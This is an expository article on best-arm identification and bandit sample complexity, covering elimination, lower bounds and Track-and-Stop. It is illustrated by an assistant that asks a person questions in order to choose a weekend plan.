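# Best-arm identification and transductive bandit designs as models of goal-directed querying

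## What does it mean to ask questions for the sake of a choice?

Best-arm identification is the statistical problem of finding the best of several options when every measurement is noisy and uses up some resource. The name comes from slot machines, which are called "one-armed bandits". A row of them makes a "multi-armed bandit", and the best arm is the machine with the highest average payout. Statisticians were already working on such problems in the 1950s under the name of ranking and identification, as Kaufmann and Garivier recount in *Learning the Distribution with Largest Mean* (2017). Researchers now apply the theory to clinical trials, website testing and systems that ask people what they want.

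Suppose an assistant has drafted ten plans for a person's weekend and must carry out one. It can show the person a plan and ask for a score from 0 to 10. The scores vary, so the same plan might get a 7 before lunch and a 6 after it. The person will answer some questions, but not hundreds. The assistant therefore has to decide which plan to ask about next, when it has asked enough, and which plan to carry out.

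### Estimating, ranking and choosing

The questions the assistant should ask depend on what the answers are for. "Learning someone's preferences" can mean finding out what each of the ten plans is worth to the person, ranking all ten, or only identifying the best one.

Carpentier, Lazaric and colleagues (2015), in *Upper-Confidence-Bound Algorithms for Active Learning in Multi-Armed Bandits*, study how to estimate several averages uniformly well from a fixed number of samples. If the learner knows how noisy each option is, the best policy is to sample each in proportion to its variance. Aznag, Cummings and Elmachtoub (2026), in *A Complexity Measure for Active Learning in Multi-group Mean Estimation*, score the same task by its worst-estimated option, using the variance σ² divided by the number of samples n. With T questions, the lowest achievable score is the sum of the variances divided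 by T. For ten equally noisy plans of variance 1, that is 10/T, and the assistant reaches it by asking about every plan equally often. This rule ignores the plans' values, so a plan the person plainly hates gets as many questions as the favourite. This is why making a choice usually takes fewer queries than estimating every value.

Ranking options is harder than choosing the best one. In *Cost-Aware Optimal Pairwise Pure Exploration*, Wu, Shi and colleagues (2025) put both tasks in one framework and count K possible answers for naming the best of K options and K! for ranking them. For ten plans, that is 10 possible answers against 3,628,800, yet nine pairwise facts settle either task. Naming the best plan requires knowing that it beats each of the other nine, while ranking them all requires knowing that each plan beats the next one down. That includes the ninth against the tenth, which may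 be hard to compare because the person may find them almost equally bad.

Asking only enough to make one choice is not always the right aim. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) aims to recover each stakeholder's whole utility vector, the weights that person gives to different outcomes, because the weights must be reused when the set of feasible policies changes. A guarantee of small loss on one set of policies does not generally carry over to another. Similarly, an assistant that asked just enough to pick among ten weekend plans may know very little about how the user would rate an eleventh.

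When only the choice matters, though, the questions can be limited to what would help make it. *Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities* (2012) describes a decision-support system that bounds how much worse its current recommendation could be than the true optimum. It asks only about quantities used to calculate that bound, and continues until the bound is acceptable. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, applied a related principle to a language-model assistant, which asks a question only if the expected improvement in the final result outweighs the burden of asking. They compared it with assistants that ask questions to reduce uncertainty about what the user means. On ambiguous factual questions, with GPT-5.4-mini as the underlying model, the uncertainty-reducing assistants were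 nearly as accurate but asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions. Language models played the users, so the ratio may not hold for people.

### Noise, gaps and stopping

The bandit model simplifies the situation to K options, each with an unknown true value. In every round, the learner picks one option and receives one noisy sample whose expected value is that option's true value. This is called "pulling an arm", and for the assistant it corresponds to a query about an option.

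Suppose the noise has variance 1, so a single score typically differs from a plan's true value by about a point. The average of n independent scores then has a typical error of 1/√n. Averaging four scores halves the error, averaging a hundred reduces it to a tenth of a point, and reducing it to a hundredth of a point requires ten thousand.

A confidence interval turns this into a range of plausible values. After 100 scores, the average plus or minus 0.2 covers the true value about 95% of the time, provided the number 100 was fixed beforehand. A learner that picks its queries based on earlier answers needs wider intervals, because the number of scores each plan receives is random. One standard bound in Kaufmann and Garivier places the upper limit √(2 log(t/δ)/n) above the average, where n is the number of scores for the plan, t counts all queries so far and δ is the tolerated chance of error.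 With 1,000 queries, 100 of them on the plan in question, and δ at 5%, the margin is 0.45, compared with 0.16 for the textbook upper limit with a fixed sample of 100.

The precision the learner needs depends on the options' gaps. An option's gap, Δ, is how far its true value falls below the best option's, and Δmin is the smallest gap among the options that are not best. Two options whose values differ by d are hard to tell apart until the errors are smaller than d. Errors shrink as 1/√n after n queries, so this takes a number of queries proportional to 1/d². Suppose the best weekend plan is worth 7, the runner-up 6.5, and the two worst plans 3.1 and 3.0. Separating the top two takes some multiple of 1/0.5² = 4 queries. Separating the bottom two would take the same multiple of 1/0.1² = 100, but an assistant that only has to choose a plan doesn't need to do this.

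*Optimal Best Arm Identification with Fixed Confidence* (Garivier and Kaufmann, 2016) defines the two usual ways to pose the problem. Under fixed confidence, the learner may name the wrong option with probability at most δ, decides when to stop, and tries to keep the expected number of queries low. Under a fixed budget, the number of queries is set in advance and the learner tries to minimize the probability of an error. Fixed confidence makes sense when the user is patient and a mistake would be serious. Products often look more like the fixed-budget version. In *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (2026), for example, the assistant has a set number of questions to uncover a user's hidden preferences before it must respond.

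Any algorithm for the problem has three parts. A sampling rule uses the answers so far to choose the next query, a stopping rule determines when to stop querying, and a recommendation rule selects an option. Edward Paulson's 1964 procedure is an early example. According to *On the Complexity of Best Arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandit Models* (2014), it introduced elimination to the fixed-confidence problem, which means sampling the surviving options equally and discarding them one after another. In a version with confidence intervals, the assistant would drop a plan once its whole interval lay below that of the leading plan, stop when only one plan remained, and recommend it. With a fixed budget, querying stops when the budget runs out, so only the sampling and recommendation rules need to be designed.

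Counting only right and wrong answers can make a learner spend many queries on differences that hardly matter. If the top two plans are worth 7 and 6.99, nobody would notice the assistant picking the second, yet ruling out that mistake takes on the order of 10,000 queries. Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz (2008), in *Pure Exploration in Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits*, therefore judge a learner by its simple regret, the difference in value between the best option and the one it recommends. Another remedy is to set a tolerance ε and accept any option within ε of the best.

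### Learning before acting, or while acting

Much of bandit research aims instead to limit losses while learning. In a trial of treatments for a severe disease, every patient who receives the worse treatment suffers for it, so the doctor has to heal and learn at once. The appropriate measure is cumulative regret, the sum of the gaps of the options chosen over all trials. Bubeck and colleagues contrast this with a company that tests several formulas for a skin cream and then sells one. Only the quality of the formula it sells matters, not how well the rejected ones moisturised the testers' skin. Problems of this kind are called pure exploration, and best-arm identification is one of them.

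Asking about weekend plans is like testing the skin cream, because a question about a bad plan takes the person no longer to answer than a question about a good one, and nobody has to live through the bad plan. If the assistant learned by carrying out plans and watching the reaction, it would be in the doctor's position, since the person would have to live through the bad plans too.

One might hope that an algorithm good at the doctor's problem would also do for the other. In the long run it does not, and the reason is instructive. Take options that either succeed or fail. A learner with low cumulative regret tries inferior options only about log n times in n rounds. Now suppose the best option, by bad luck, fails every time the learner tries it. It looks inferior, so the learner gives up on it after some c·log n attempts and recommends something else. If the option's true success rate is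 μ, such a losing streak has probability (1−μ)^(c·log n), which is just a negative power of n. The expected simple regret can therefore shrink no faster than a power of n, whereas a learner that spreads its queries evenly gets a simple regret that shrinks exponentially. (The formal theorem of Bubeck and colleagues requires at least three options and allows for relabelling them, so that a learner cannot escape the bound by a lucky habit of always naming the same one.)

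The theorem matters when n is large. For small and moderate n, the same paper shows that strategies designed for low cumulative regret can give better recommendations than sampling all options evenly. This exception is important here because people answer few questions. Even sampling is also a weak baseline. Methods designed for best-arm identification instead concentrate on the close contenders. In one run of 1,408 rounds that Kaufmann and Garivier plot, such a method sampled the near-best options more often than a regret-minimising algorithm did, and ended with tighter intervals around them. Separating experimentation from commitment is, in turn, inefficient when the goal is low cumulative regret. With two options and Gaussian noise, a company that experiments first and commits afterwards incurs at least twice the cumulative regret of one that uses the best continuous strategy.

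### From slot machines to a person's preferences

When this theory is applied to preferences, the options are a system's possible behaviours, such as plans, replies or robot movements, and the queries are questions to a person. The value of an option is that person's reward, a number for how much they want the behaviour, and noise is whatever makes their answers deviate from that reward.

The linear reward model uses the fact that options usually have features in common. It describes each option by a list of features and takes its value to be a weighted sum of them, with unknown weights θ that are specific to the person. *Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries* (Pădurean, Kamalaruban et al., 2025) uses dinner suggestions with two features, spiciness and plant-based protein, each running from −1 to 1. A hypothetical diner with weights θ = (−1, 2) dislikes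 spicy food and strongly prefers plant-based protein. For this diner, a mild lentil soup at (−0.8, 1) is worth 0.8 + 2 = 2.8, a spicy tofu dish at (0.9, 1) is worth 1.1, and an equally spicy chicken curry at (0.9, −1) is worth −2.9. The system has to learn only the two weights, however long the menu is. An answer about the curry therefore also gives information about the soup, and a useful question may be about a dish that nobody intends to cook.

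Pădurean and colleagues used this idea to build a system that chooses among 20 candidate replies by showing the user two at a time. One is the reply that looks best under the current estimate of θ, and the other is the reply that could beat it by the widest margin under any θ that is still plausible. When that margin falls below a threshold, the system stops and returns the current favourite. They tested the system with 960 participants, fixing the number of comparisons in advance. After ten comparisons, participants who judged food suggestions by their own tastes preferred the system's pick to a default reply 85.8% of the time, compared with 76.7% when the pairs were random. That difference is a little under two standard errors, which is weak evidence on its own, but the targeted questions did better than random ones in all eight settings of the study.

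The model that likens people to slot machines relies on assumptions that can each fail. One is that a person has a stable reward for every option, and another is that only these rewards and random noise affect the answers. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) points out that the usual model of comparisons leaves out attention, although a person looking at two robot trajectories may notice only some of the differences. Counting queries adds the assumption that each one uses the same amount of resources. *Learning with a Budget* (2026) drops that assumption for bandits in general, and a person may well find some questions more tiring than others.

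Noise needs the most careful treatment. In the bandit model, the learner can ask the same question a hundred times and average the answers, but a person who hears a question twice in five minutes will probably just repeat the first answer. Pădurean and colleagues treated every answer as free of noise and discarded any θ that contradicted it. Their system needed far fewer comparisons than the version that allowed for noise, but one careless click can rule out the person's true weights. The sample counts from bandit theory hold when errors are independent. If a person makes the same error every time, asking again does not average it out.

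## Why does finding the best option take fewer samples than estimating every value?

Most options are usually much worse than the best, and a learner can rule them out with rough estimates. It then needs precise estimates only for the few options that are close to the best. How many samples this saves depends on the gaps in value between the best option and the others, and for some sets of gaps it saves none.

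### The cost of separating two options

Suppose a learner queries each of two options n times, and each query has Gaussian noise with variance 1. Each average then has variance 1/n, so their difference has variance 2/n. The learner picks the wrong option if noise reverses the sign of the true difference Δ, which happens with probability at most exp(−nΔ²/4). Setting this bound equal to the allowed error probability δ gives n = (4/Δ²) log(1/δ) queries per option, or (8/Δ²) log(1/δ) in total. With δ at 5%, the total is about 96 queries when Δ is 0.5 and about 2,400 when Δ is 0.1.

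*On the Complexity of Best Arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandit Models* proves that when the two values are unknown, no reliable method can improve on the factor 8/Δ² as δ goes to zero, even by watching the answers and stopping early. If the learner knew the two values and only had to find out which option had which, stopping early would cut the number of samples to a quarter, (2/Δ²) log(1/δ).

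### Ten options

In another version of the weekend example, the best of the ten plans is worth 7.0, the runner-up 6.9 and the other eight 6.5 each. The runner-up has a gap of 0.1 and the other eight have gaps of 0.5. Leaving out constants and the factor log(1/δ), an option with gap Δ takes 1/Δ² samples, so the runner-up takes 100 and each of the other eight takes 4.

A learner that queries every plan equally often cannot finish until it has separated the top two. By then each plan has received 100 units, for a total of 1,000. For K options, the total is K/Δmin². Estimating every value to within about Δmin takes the same total, because the worst-case score used by Aznag and colleagues is K/T after T evenly spread queries, and it falls to Δmin² when T reaches K/Δmin².

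A learner that only has to find the best plan needs 100 units for the runner-up and 4 for each of the 8 poor plans. It also needs 100 for the best plan, because a comparison with the runner-up is only as precise as the less precise of the two averages. The total is 100 + 32 + 100 = 232 units, less than a quarter of the 1,000 needed to estimate every plan's value.

The standard measure of difficulty, H, is the sum of 1/Δ² over the options that are not best. Here H is 132, and identification costs on the order of H + 1/Δmin². (Some papers count the best option's own term as part of H.)

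Kaufmann and Garivier give formulas that convert these units into numbers of queries. For small δ, the best possible method needs between two and four times (H + 1/Δmin²) log(1/δ) queries, and equal sampling needs (4K/Δmin²) log(1/δ). At δ = 5%, these formulas give roughly 1,400 to 2,800 queries for the ten plans, against 12,000 with equal sampling. Even the best method needs many queries to resolve a gap one tenth the size of the noise.

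### Successive elimination

The split into 100, 32 and 100 relies on knowing which plans are poor, and the learner has to discover that from the same noisy answers. Even-Dar, Mannor and Mansour (2006), in *Action Elimination and Stopping Conditions for the Multi-Armed Bandit and Reinforcement Learning*, analysed successive elimination, which adds an explicit confidence radius to Paulson's elimination idea. After round t, each surviving option has t answers and the same radius α_t. The learner drops every option whose average is at least 2α_t below the highest average, and starts another round if more than one option remains.

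For noise of variance 1, a suitable radius is α_t = √(2 log(cKt²/δ)/t), with c = 4. (The original version is for answers between 0 and 1, which vary less, and omits the factor of 2 before the logarithm.) The radius shrinks roughly as 1/√t. The logarithm makes it shrink more slowly, to allow for the learner checking up to K averages after every round, when a single misleading check could eliminate the best option. With this radius, the probability that an average is off by more than α_t in round t is at most 2δ/(cKt²). The terms 1/t² add up to about 1.64 over all rounds, so the probability of any such error, over all options and rounds, stays below δ however long the process runs.

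The rest of the proof assumes that no such error occurs. The average of a rival with gap Δ can then exceed the best option's by at most 2α_t − Δ. This is less than 2α_t, so the learner never drops the best option. The rival's average is also at least Δ − 2α_t below the highest average, so the learner drops it by the time α_t has shrunk to Δ/4, which takes on the order of log(K/(δΔ))/Δ² rounds. The best option stays until the last rival is dropped, so it receives as many queries as the runner-up. Summing the queries over all options gives H + 1/Δmin² again, up to logarithmic factors.

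In the ten-plan example with δ = 5%, if the averages stay close to the true values, the eight poor plans drop out after about 630 rounds and the runner-up after about 21,300, for a total of about 47,600 queries. A learner with the same radius that kept asking about all ten plans until the end would need 213,000. The ratio of about 4.5 is close to the 4.3 calculated from the units, but both totals are many times larger than necessary because the radius is so conservative. Jamieson and Nowak, in *Best-arm Identification Algorithms for Multi-Armed Bandits in the Fixed Confidence Setting*, replaced it with a radius that widens only with the logarithm of log t, and elimination stopped substantially sooner in their simulations.

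### Why no reliable method can do much better

If one of the poor plans, worth 6.5, were instead worth slightly more than 7.0 and the other nine stayed the same, a reliable learner would have to recommend it. Only answers about that plan can distinguish this case from the real one, so the learner must ask about it often enough to rule the case out. A set of values under which a different option would be best is called an alternative, and every option that is not best has one in which only its own value changes.

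Mannor and Tsitsiklis (2004), in *The Sample Complexity of Exploration in the Multi-Armed Bandit Problem*, used this argument to prove the classical lower bound, of order H log(1/δ). They worked with options that either succeed or fail, and the sum in their bound leaves out some options far below the best. *On the Complexity of Best Arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandit Models* later gave a bound with explicit constants and a term for every option. For Gaussian noise of variance 1 and δ up to 0.15, an option with gap Δ needs at least (2/Δ²) log(1/(2.4δ)) queries on average, and the best option needs at least as many as this formula gives for the runner-up. At δ = 5%, the lower bound is 17 queries for each poor plan and 424 for each of the top two, or 984 altogether.

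The bound covers only learners that are reliable whatever the true values are. It doesn't apply to an assistant that always recommends the third plan on the list, which needs no queries and is right whenever that plan is best. The bound also leaves out most of the extra samples a learner needs because it doesn't know the gaps in advance. *Gap Entropy and Almost Instance-Wise Optimal Best-Arm Identification* (Yao, Zhao and Zhou, 2026) has since worked out this extra requirement almost completely.

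### When the saving disappears

If all nine rivals instead have a gap of 0.1, H becomes 900, the best plan adds 100, and identification takes 1,000 units, the same as equal sampling, because no plan is poor enough to rule out with fewer samples. According to Kaufmann and Garivier's constants, even an ideal method could save at most half the queries here, by dividing them less evenly between the best plan and its rivals.

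Dividing the cost of equal sampling by the cost of identification gives a general formula for the saving:

K / (1 + Σ (Δmin/Δᵢ)²), where the sum runs over the options that are not best.

The denominator effectively counts the serious contenders. The best option and the runner-up count as one each, and an option whose gap is five times the runner-up's counts as 1/25. The first example has 2.32 contenders among ten plans, so the saving is 10/2.32, or about 4.3. If all the gaps are equal, all ten plans are contenders. Two equally noisy options always count as two contenders, so identification saves nothing, whatever the gap. When the learner can't use an answer about one option to learn about another, a large saving requires many options that are clearly worse than the runner-up.

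The saving can then be very large. Suppose one of K options trails the best by 1/√K and all the others trail the best by 1. Identifying the best option takes about 3K units of sampling, whereas sampling every option equally takes K². *On Finding the Largest Mean Among Many* (2013) describes problems with n options where an adaptive learner succeeds with a number of samples proportional to n, while every learner that fixes its queries in advance needs at least on the order of n^1.98. A learner with a fixed plan can't use early answers to find which options it can sample less, so it has to sample each one as if it might be the best.

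The comparison so far assumes estimates about as precise as the smallest gap. Estimating ten values to within a typical error of e takes 10/e² units. With e = 0.1 that is 1,000, but with e = 0.5 it is only 40, compared with 232 for identifying the best plan. The two totals are equal at an error of about 0.21. Rough estimates of all ten plans can therefore take fewer queries than finding the best one, although they could not separate 7.0 from 6.9.

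### Settling for nearly the best

Successive elimination adapts easily to a learner that will accept any option within ε of the best. The adapted version also stops once each of the k surviving options has received on the order of (1/ε²) log(k/δ) queries, and returns the one with the highest average. This caps the number of queries made to options the learner would accept anyway.

The simplest method for this goal queries every option equally often and picks the one with the highest average, which takes on the order of (K/ε²) log(K/δ) samples. The K appears inside the logarithm because having more options makes it more likely that some poor one looks better than the best by luck. Even-Dar and colleagues removed that K with median elimination. In each round, the learner queries all the remaining options equally and drops the half with the lower averages. A round may drop the best option, as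 long as it keeps one nearly as good. If the best option's average is reasonably accurate, the round fails only when enough poor options beat it to fill the upper half, and the probability of that does not grow with K.

The first round allows a loss of ε/4 and a failure probability of δ/2. Each later round allows three quarters of the previous loss and half the previous failure probability, so the losses add up to at most ε and the failure probabilities to at most δ. Each new round has half as many options and needs a little over 16/9 times as many queries per option, so the number of queries per round eventually shrinks. The total number of queries is of order (K/ε²) log(1/δ). Mannor and Tsitsiklis proved that no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor in the worst case.

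The constant matters a great deal, though. For ten options and δ = 5%, the first round of median elimination alone uses about 13 times as many queries as the entire simple method. With the sample sizes that Even-Dar and colleagues specify, median elimination uses fewer queries than the simple method only when there are more than 10^600 options. Jamieson and Nowak tested a method for finding the exact best option that uses median elimination as a subroutine. In theory, the number of queries it needs grows at the optimal rate, but in their tests it barely did better than equal sampling. *An Optimal Elimination Algorithm for Learning a Best Arm* (2020) improves the constant. Its worst-case number of queries for elimination methods is close to (K/(2ε²)) log(1/δ), whereas the original analysis of median elimination has 576 in place of the 1/2.

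### What the learner still does not know

When successive elimination ends, the learner knows the values of the discarded options only roughly. In the ten-plan run above, the average for each poor plan comes from about 630 answers and has a typical error of 0.04. For the top two plans, with 21,300 answers each, the typical error is 0.007. If the eight poor plans differed from one another by a few hundredths of a point, the assistant could not rank them reliably.

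The averages are also biased. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019), in *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?*, show that the expected error in an option's average is −Cov(average, number of samples) divided by the expected number of samples. A poor plan that gets lucky scores is kept, and further answers pull its average back down, while one that gets unlucky scores is dropped with its low average unchanged. Discarded plans therefore tend to look worse than they are. The winner's average tends to be too high, because high scores for the best plan eliminate its rivals sooner and end the questioning before further answers can correct it. Choosing the plan with the highest average adds to this upward bias. If ten equally good plans each received a single score, the top score would overstate its plan's value by about 1.5 points on average.

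The recommended plan is still guaranteed to be the best with probability at least 1 − δ. But if an assistant kept these averages as a record of the person's tastes, the record would be distorted. If the top two plans both became unavailable, the assistant would have to ask about the other eight again.

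## What is the smallest number of samples that can suffice?

For the ten weekend plans whose runner-up trails by 0.1, the results so far imply that the best possible method needs between 1,400 and 2,800 queries at δ = 5%. Garivier and Kaufmann replaced such ranges with an exact figure for small δ, about 2,600 for these plans. Their argument also shows how an ideal learner would divide its queries among the options, and they built an algorithm that aims for that division.

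### How much evidence a reliable learner needs

Like the earlier lower bound, the argument compares the true values with an alternative set of values under which a different option is best. Statisticians call this a change of measure, because it evaluates the same answers under two probability distributions. Each answer has a probability density under the true values and another under the alternative. The logarithm of the first divided by the second measures how strongly the answer supports the true values over the alternative, and these logarithms add up over successive answers. With Gaussian noise of variance 1, an answer about an option worth μ in truth and λ under the alternative contributes (μ − λ)²/2 on average. If the runner-up is worth 6.9 in truth and 7.1 under the alternative, each answer about it contributes 0.02 on average. Answers about an option with the same value in both cases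 contribute nothing.

Let N_a be the number of times the learner asks about option a. The expected total is then the sum of E[N_a] (μ_a − λ_a)²/2 over all options. By Wald's lemma, this holds even though the learner uses earlier answers to choose its queries and decide when to stop.

Reliability sets a minimum for this total. Under the true values, the learner may recommend something other than the best option with probability at most δ. Under the alternative, that same option is no longer best, so the learner has to recommend something else with probability at least 1 − δ. Its recommendation depends only on the answers, and so cannot separate the two cases better than the answers themselves do. Kaufmann and Garivier express this as an inequality:

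Σ E[N_a] (μ_a − λ_a)²/2 ≥ kl(1 − δ, δ), where kl(1 − δ, δ) = (1 − 2δ) log((1 − δ)/δ).

The right-hand side is the average evidence from one toss of a coin that lands heads with probability 1 − δ, when the alternative is a coin that lands heads with probability δ. It is zero at δ = 50%, where a blind guess between two options is already reliable enough. At δ = 5% it is 2.65, a little less than log(1/δ), which is 3.00, and the ratio of the two approaches 1 as δ shrinks.

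### Combining all the alternatives

The inequality has to hold for every alternative at once. Let w_a be option a's share of the expected queries. The evidence per query against an alternative is then Σ w_a (μ_a − λ_a)²/2, and the alternative with the lowest rate takes longest to rule out. Moving queries from one option to another raises the rate against some alternatives and lowers it against others. The best division makes the lowest rate as high as possible, and 1/T* denotes the rate it achieves:

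1/T* = max over w of min over alternatives λ of Σ w_a (μ_a − λ_a)²/2.

Since no learner can collect evidence against its worst alternative faster than this, the expected number of queries before it stops, E[τ], satisfies

E[τ] ≥ T* kl(1 − δ, δ).

Garivier and Kaufmann call T* the characteristic time. *Non-Asymptotic Analysis of (Sticky) Track-and-Stop* (Poiani, Bernasconi and Celli, 2025) describes the formula as a game in which one player picks the shares and the other picks the alternative hardest to rule out.

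With Gaussian noise, the search over alternatives comes down to one calculation per rival. For rival j to catch up with the best option b, only those two values need to change. Suppose both move to a common value m. (Strictly, j has to end up slightly higher, but the excess can be as small as one likes.) The rate is then w_b(μ_b − m)²/2 + w_j(μ_j − m)²/2, which is lowest when m is the average of the two values weighted by their shares. Substituting that m gives the rate of evidence against rival j:

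w_b w_j/(w_b + w_j) · Δ_j²/2.

After n queries, the difference between the two averages has variance (1/w_b + 1/w_j)/n, so the total evidence against j is its squared gap divided by twice that variance.

The earlier lower bound, 984 queries for the ten plans, used only alternatives in which one value changes. For two equally sampled options that are Δ apart, raising the worse one to the level of the better one gives a rate of Δ²/4, while moving both to the midpoint gives Δ²/8. Ruling out the second alternative takes twice as many queries, and the earlier bound did not include it.

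### The best division of queries

With two options, the shares add up to 1, so w_b w_j/(w_b + w_j) is w_b(1 − w_b). This is largest when the shares are equal, where it equals 1/4. The best rate is therefore Δ²/8, and T* = 8/Δ².

With K options and equal gaps, every rival should get the same share, (1 − w_b)/(K − 1). Inverting the rate gives

T* = (2/Δ²) · min over w_b of [1/w_b + (K − 1)/(1 − w_b)].

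Setting the derivative to zero gives (1 − w_b)/w_b = √(K − 1). The best option's share is then 1/(1 + √(K − 1)), and

T* = 2(1 + √(K − 1))²/Δ².

For ten options with gaps of 0.1, the square root of the number of rivals is 3 and T* is 2 × 16/0.01 = 3,200. The best option gets a quarter of the queries and each rival a twelfth, because each answer about the best option improves all nine comparisons. At δ = 5%, T* log(1/δ) is about 9,600 queries, with 2,400 for the best option and 800 for each rival. The strict lower bound replaces log(1/δ), which is 3.00, with 2.65 and comes to 8,480. Equal sampling would multiply log(1/δ) by 4,000 instead of 3,200, so the ideal division saves a fifth of the queries. The saving approaches a half as the number of equally close rivals grows.

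*A Non-asymptotic Approach to Best-Arm Identification for Gaussian Bandits* (Barrier, Garivier and Kocák, 2021) gives a quick way to compute the answer when the gaps are unequal. Under the best division, evidence against every rival grows at the same rate, because otherwise the learner could do better by moving queries from a rival against which evidence grows faster to those against which it grows more slowly. The method first finds the number r for which the terms 1/(rΔ_j² − 1)² sum to 1 over the rivals. Rival j's share is then 1/(rΔ_j² − 1) times the best option's share, w_b, and T* = 2r/w_b. Newton's method finds r in a few steps, each of which takes time proportional to the number of options.

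For the plans worth 7.0, 6.9 and 6.5 (eight of them), this gives T* ≈ 865. Out of 2,600 queries, each of the top two plans gets about 1,200 (46%), and each poor plan gets about 24 (just under 1%). The runner-up gets 49 times as many queries as a poor plan, although a simple 1/Δ² rule would give it 25 times as many. The best plan's average is very accurate, so when a poor plan is compared with it, nearly all the tolerable error may come from the poor plan's own average. The runner-up's comparison can tolerate much less error, and the best plan's average accounts for half of that.

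With Gaussian noise, the best option always gets the largest share of the samples, but with yes-or-no answers it may not. Garivier and Kaufmann give an example with success rates of 50%, 10% and 2%, where the ideal shares are 39%, 42% and 19%.

### Track-and-Stop

The ideal shares depend on the true values, which the learner is trying to find out. Garivier and Kaufmann's algorithm, Track-and-Stop, estimates them along the way. It asks about every option once and then repeats four steps:

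1. Compute the average answer for each option.
2. Compute the shares that would be ideal if these averages were the true values.
3. Ask about the option that is furthest behind its share.
4. Test whether the evidence is strong enough to stop.

"Furthest behind" can be measured against the latest computed shares or against the sum of all shares computed so far. The first version usually needs slightly fewer queries in simulations, and the second is steadier and easier to analyse.

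Early averages can mislead the learner. If the best plan gets two low scores by chance, its computed share may be so small that the learner would hardly ever ask about it again and so never correct the mistake. Track-and-Stop therefore forces some exploration. Whenever an option has received fewer than √t − K/2 of the t queries so far, the algorithm skips steps 2 and 3 and asks about the option with the fewest. Garivier and Kaufmann found that these queries rarely matter in practice. But when the second- and third-best options are equal, a learner without forced queries may have a positive probability of never stopping.

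Forced exploration wastes queries when many options are poor. After 2,600 queries about the ten plans, it requires about 46 for each poor plan, nearly twice the ideal 24. The ideal number overtakes the forced minimum only after about 10,000 queries. The minimum grows like √t, so it eventually becomes a negligible fraction of the total and can be ignored in the theory for very small δ. Barrier and colleagues object that the choice of √t is arbitrary, since the proofs only need a minimum between a constant and a fixed fraction of t.

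The stopping test, which goes back to the statistician Herman Chernoff's work in 1959, compares the leader with each rival. If the two have N_a and N_b answers and their averages differ by D, the evidence that the leader is really ahead is

Z = N_a N_b/(N_a + N_b) · D²/2.

Z is the rate from the lower bound multiplied by the number of queries, with estimates in place of the true values. It is also the logarithm of a likelihood ratio. The numerator is the likelihood of the answers under the best-fitting values, and the denominator is their highest likelihood under any values that make the rival at least as good as the leader. With 100 answers each for the leader and the rival, and a difference of 0.5 between them, Z is 6.25, which corresponds to a ratio of about 500 to 1. Track-and-Stop ends when Z exceeds a threshold for every rival, and it recommends the leader.

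For yes-or-no answers, Garivier and Kaufmann proved that a threshold of log(2(K − 1)t/δ) keeps the probability of error below δ. A threshold of log(1/δ) would be too low because the learner makes many checks, as in successive elimination. The guarantee holds for any sampling rule, even one that divides the queries badly. For Gaussian answers, their threshold has a similar form, with a constant that they leave unspecified.

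Once the averages and shares have settled near their ideal values, the weakest Z grows at a rate of about 1/T* per query. The threshold is log(1/δ) plus terms that grow only with log t. For very small δ, these extra terms are small compared with log(1/δ), so the learner stops after about T* log(1/δ) queries, which matches the lower bound.

### How close it comes in simulations

Garivier and Kaufmann tested Track-and-Stop on options that either succeed or fail, with δ = 10% and 3,000 runs per problem. In the first problem, the success rates were 50%, 45%, 43% and 40%. Track-and-Stop took 4,052 queries on average, while an elimination method based on confidence intervals took 9,590. Elimination needed only 4,516 queries when it used the same likelihood ratios as Track-and-Stop to discard options, so most of the improvement came from the stopping test.

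In the second problem, one option succeeded 30% of the time and four rivals between 18% and 21%. Likelihood ratios reduced the queries elimination needed only slightly, from 3,334 to 3,078, while Track-and-Stop needed just 1,406. Garivier and Kaufmann point out that elimination has to query its last two remaining options equally often, whereas the ideal division gives the best option a third more queries than the runner-up. They also tried a variant that queries only the leader or its closest challenger, which used a further 2 to 3% fewer queries in both problems. Top-two sampling develops this idea further.

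Barrier and colleagues compared Track-and-Stop with the lower bound. They used five options with means of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.4, with Gaussian noise of variance 1, and averaged over 1,000 runs. Their threshold was lower than theory had justified, but the error rate still appeared to stay within δ.

| Permitted error δ | Lower bound | Track-and-Stop | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,476 | 3,477 | 2,001 |
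| 1% | 3,782 | 5,584 | 1,802 |
| 0.001% | 9,669 | 11,439 | 1,770 |

Track-and-Stop needed 2.4 times as many queries as the lower bound at δ = 10%, but only 1.2 times as many at δ = 0.001%. The difference between its average and the bound stayed between about 1,800 and 2,000 queries. Reducing δ from 1% to 0.001% raised the lower bound by 5,887 queries and the actual average by 5,855. In this problem, T* therefore gives a very good estimate of the additional queries needed for more certainty, about 2.3T* for each tenfold reduction in δ, but a poor estimate of the total at ordinary error rates.

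Elimination with likelihood ratios used slightly fewer queries than Track-and-Stop, 3,124 at an allowed error rate of 10% and 5,419 at 1%, but it made a few more mistakes. This problem suits elimination because the top two options are well ahead of the rest and should get almost equal shares of the queries.

### What "asymptotically optimal" promises

An algorithm is asymptotically optimal if its number of queries, divided by log(1/δ), approaches T* as δ goes to zero. This guarantee applies to each set of true values separately, so it is stronger than a worst-case guarantee. *A General Framework for E-process Stopping Rules in Best-Arm Identification* (2026) distinguishes two versions. In the almost-sure version, the limit of this ratio is at most T* with probability 1. In the expectation version, the average number of queries must meet the same limit, which also rules out rare runs so long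 that they raise the average. Track-and-Stop satisfies both versions for yes-or-no answers. For Gaussian answers, it can get arbitrarily close to T* with a suitable choice of threshold.

Neither version bounds the number of queries at a given δ, and that number can be much larger than the limit suggests. For the ten options with equal gaps of 0.1, the limit suggests 9,600 queries at δ = 5%. A learner that used the proven threshold for yes-or-no answers, and had exact estimates and shares from the start, would stop when t/3,200 reached log(18t/δ), at about 54,000 queries. With δ at 10⁻¹⁰⁰, the same calculation exceeds the limit by only 7%, but choosing a weekend plan doesn't require that much certainty. The lower threshold that Barrier and colleagues used in their simulations, log((log t + 1)/δ), would reduce the 54,000 to about 17,000.

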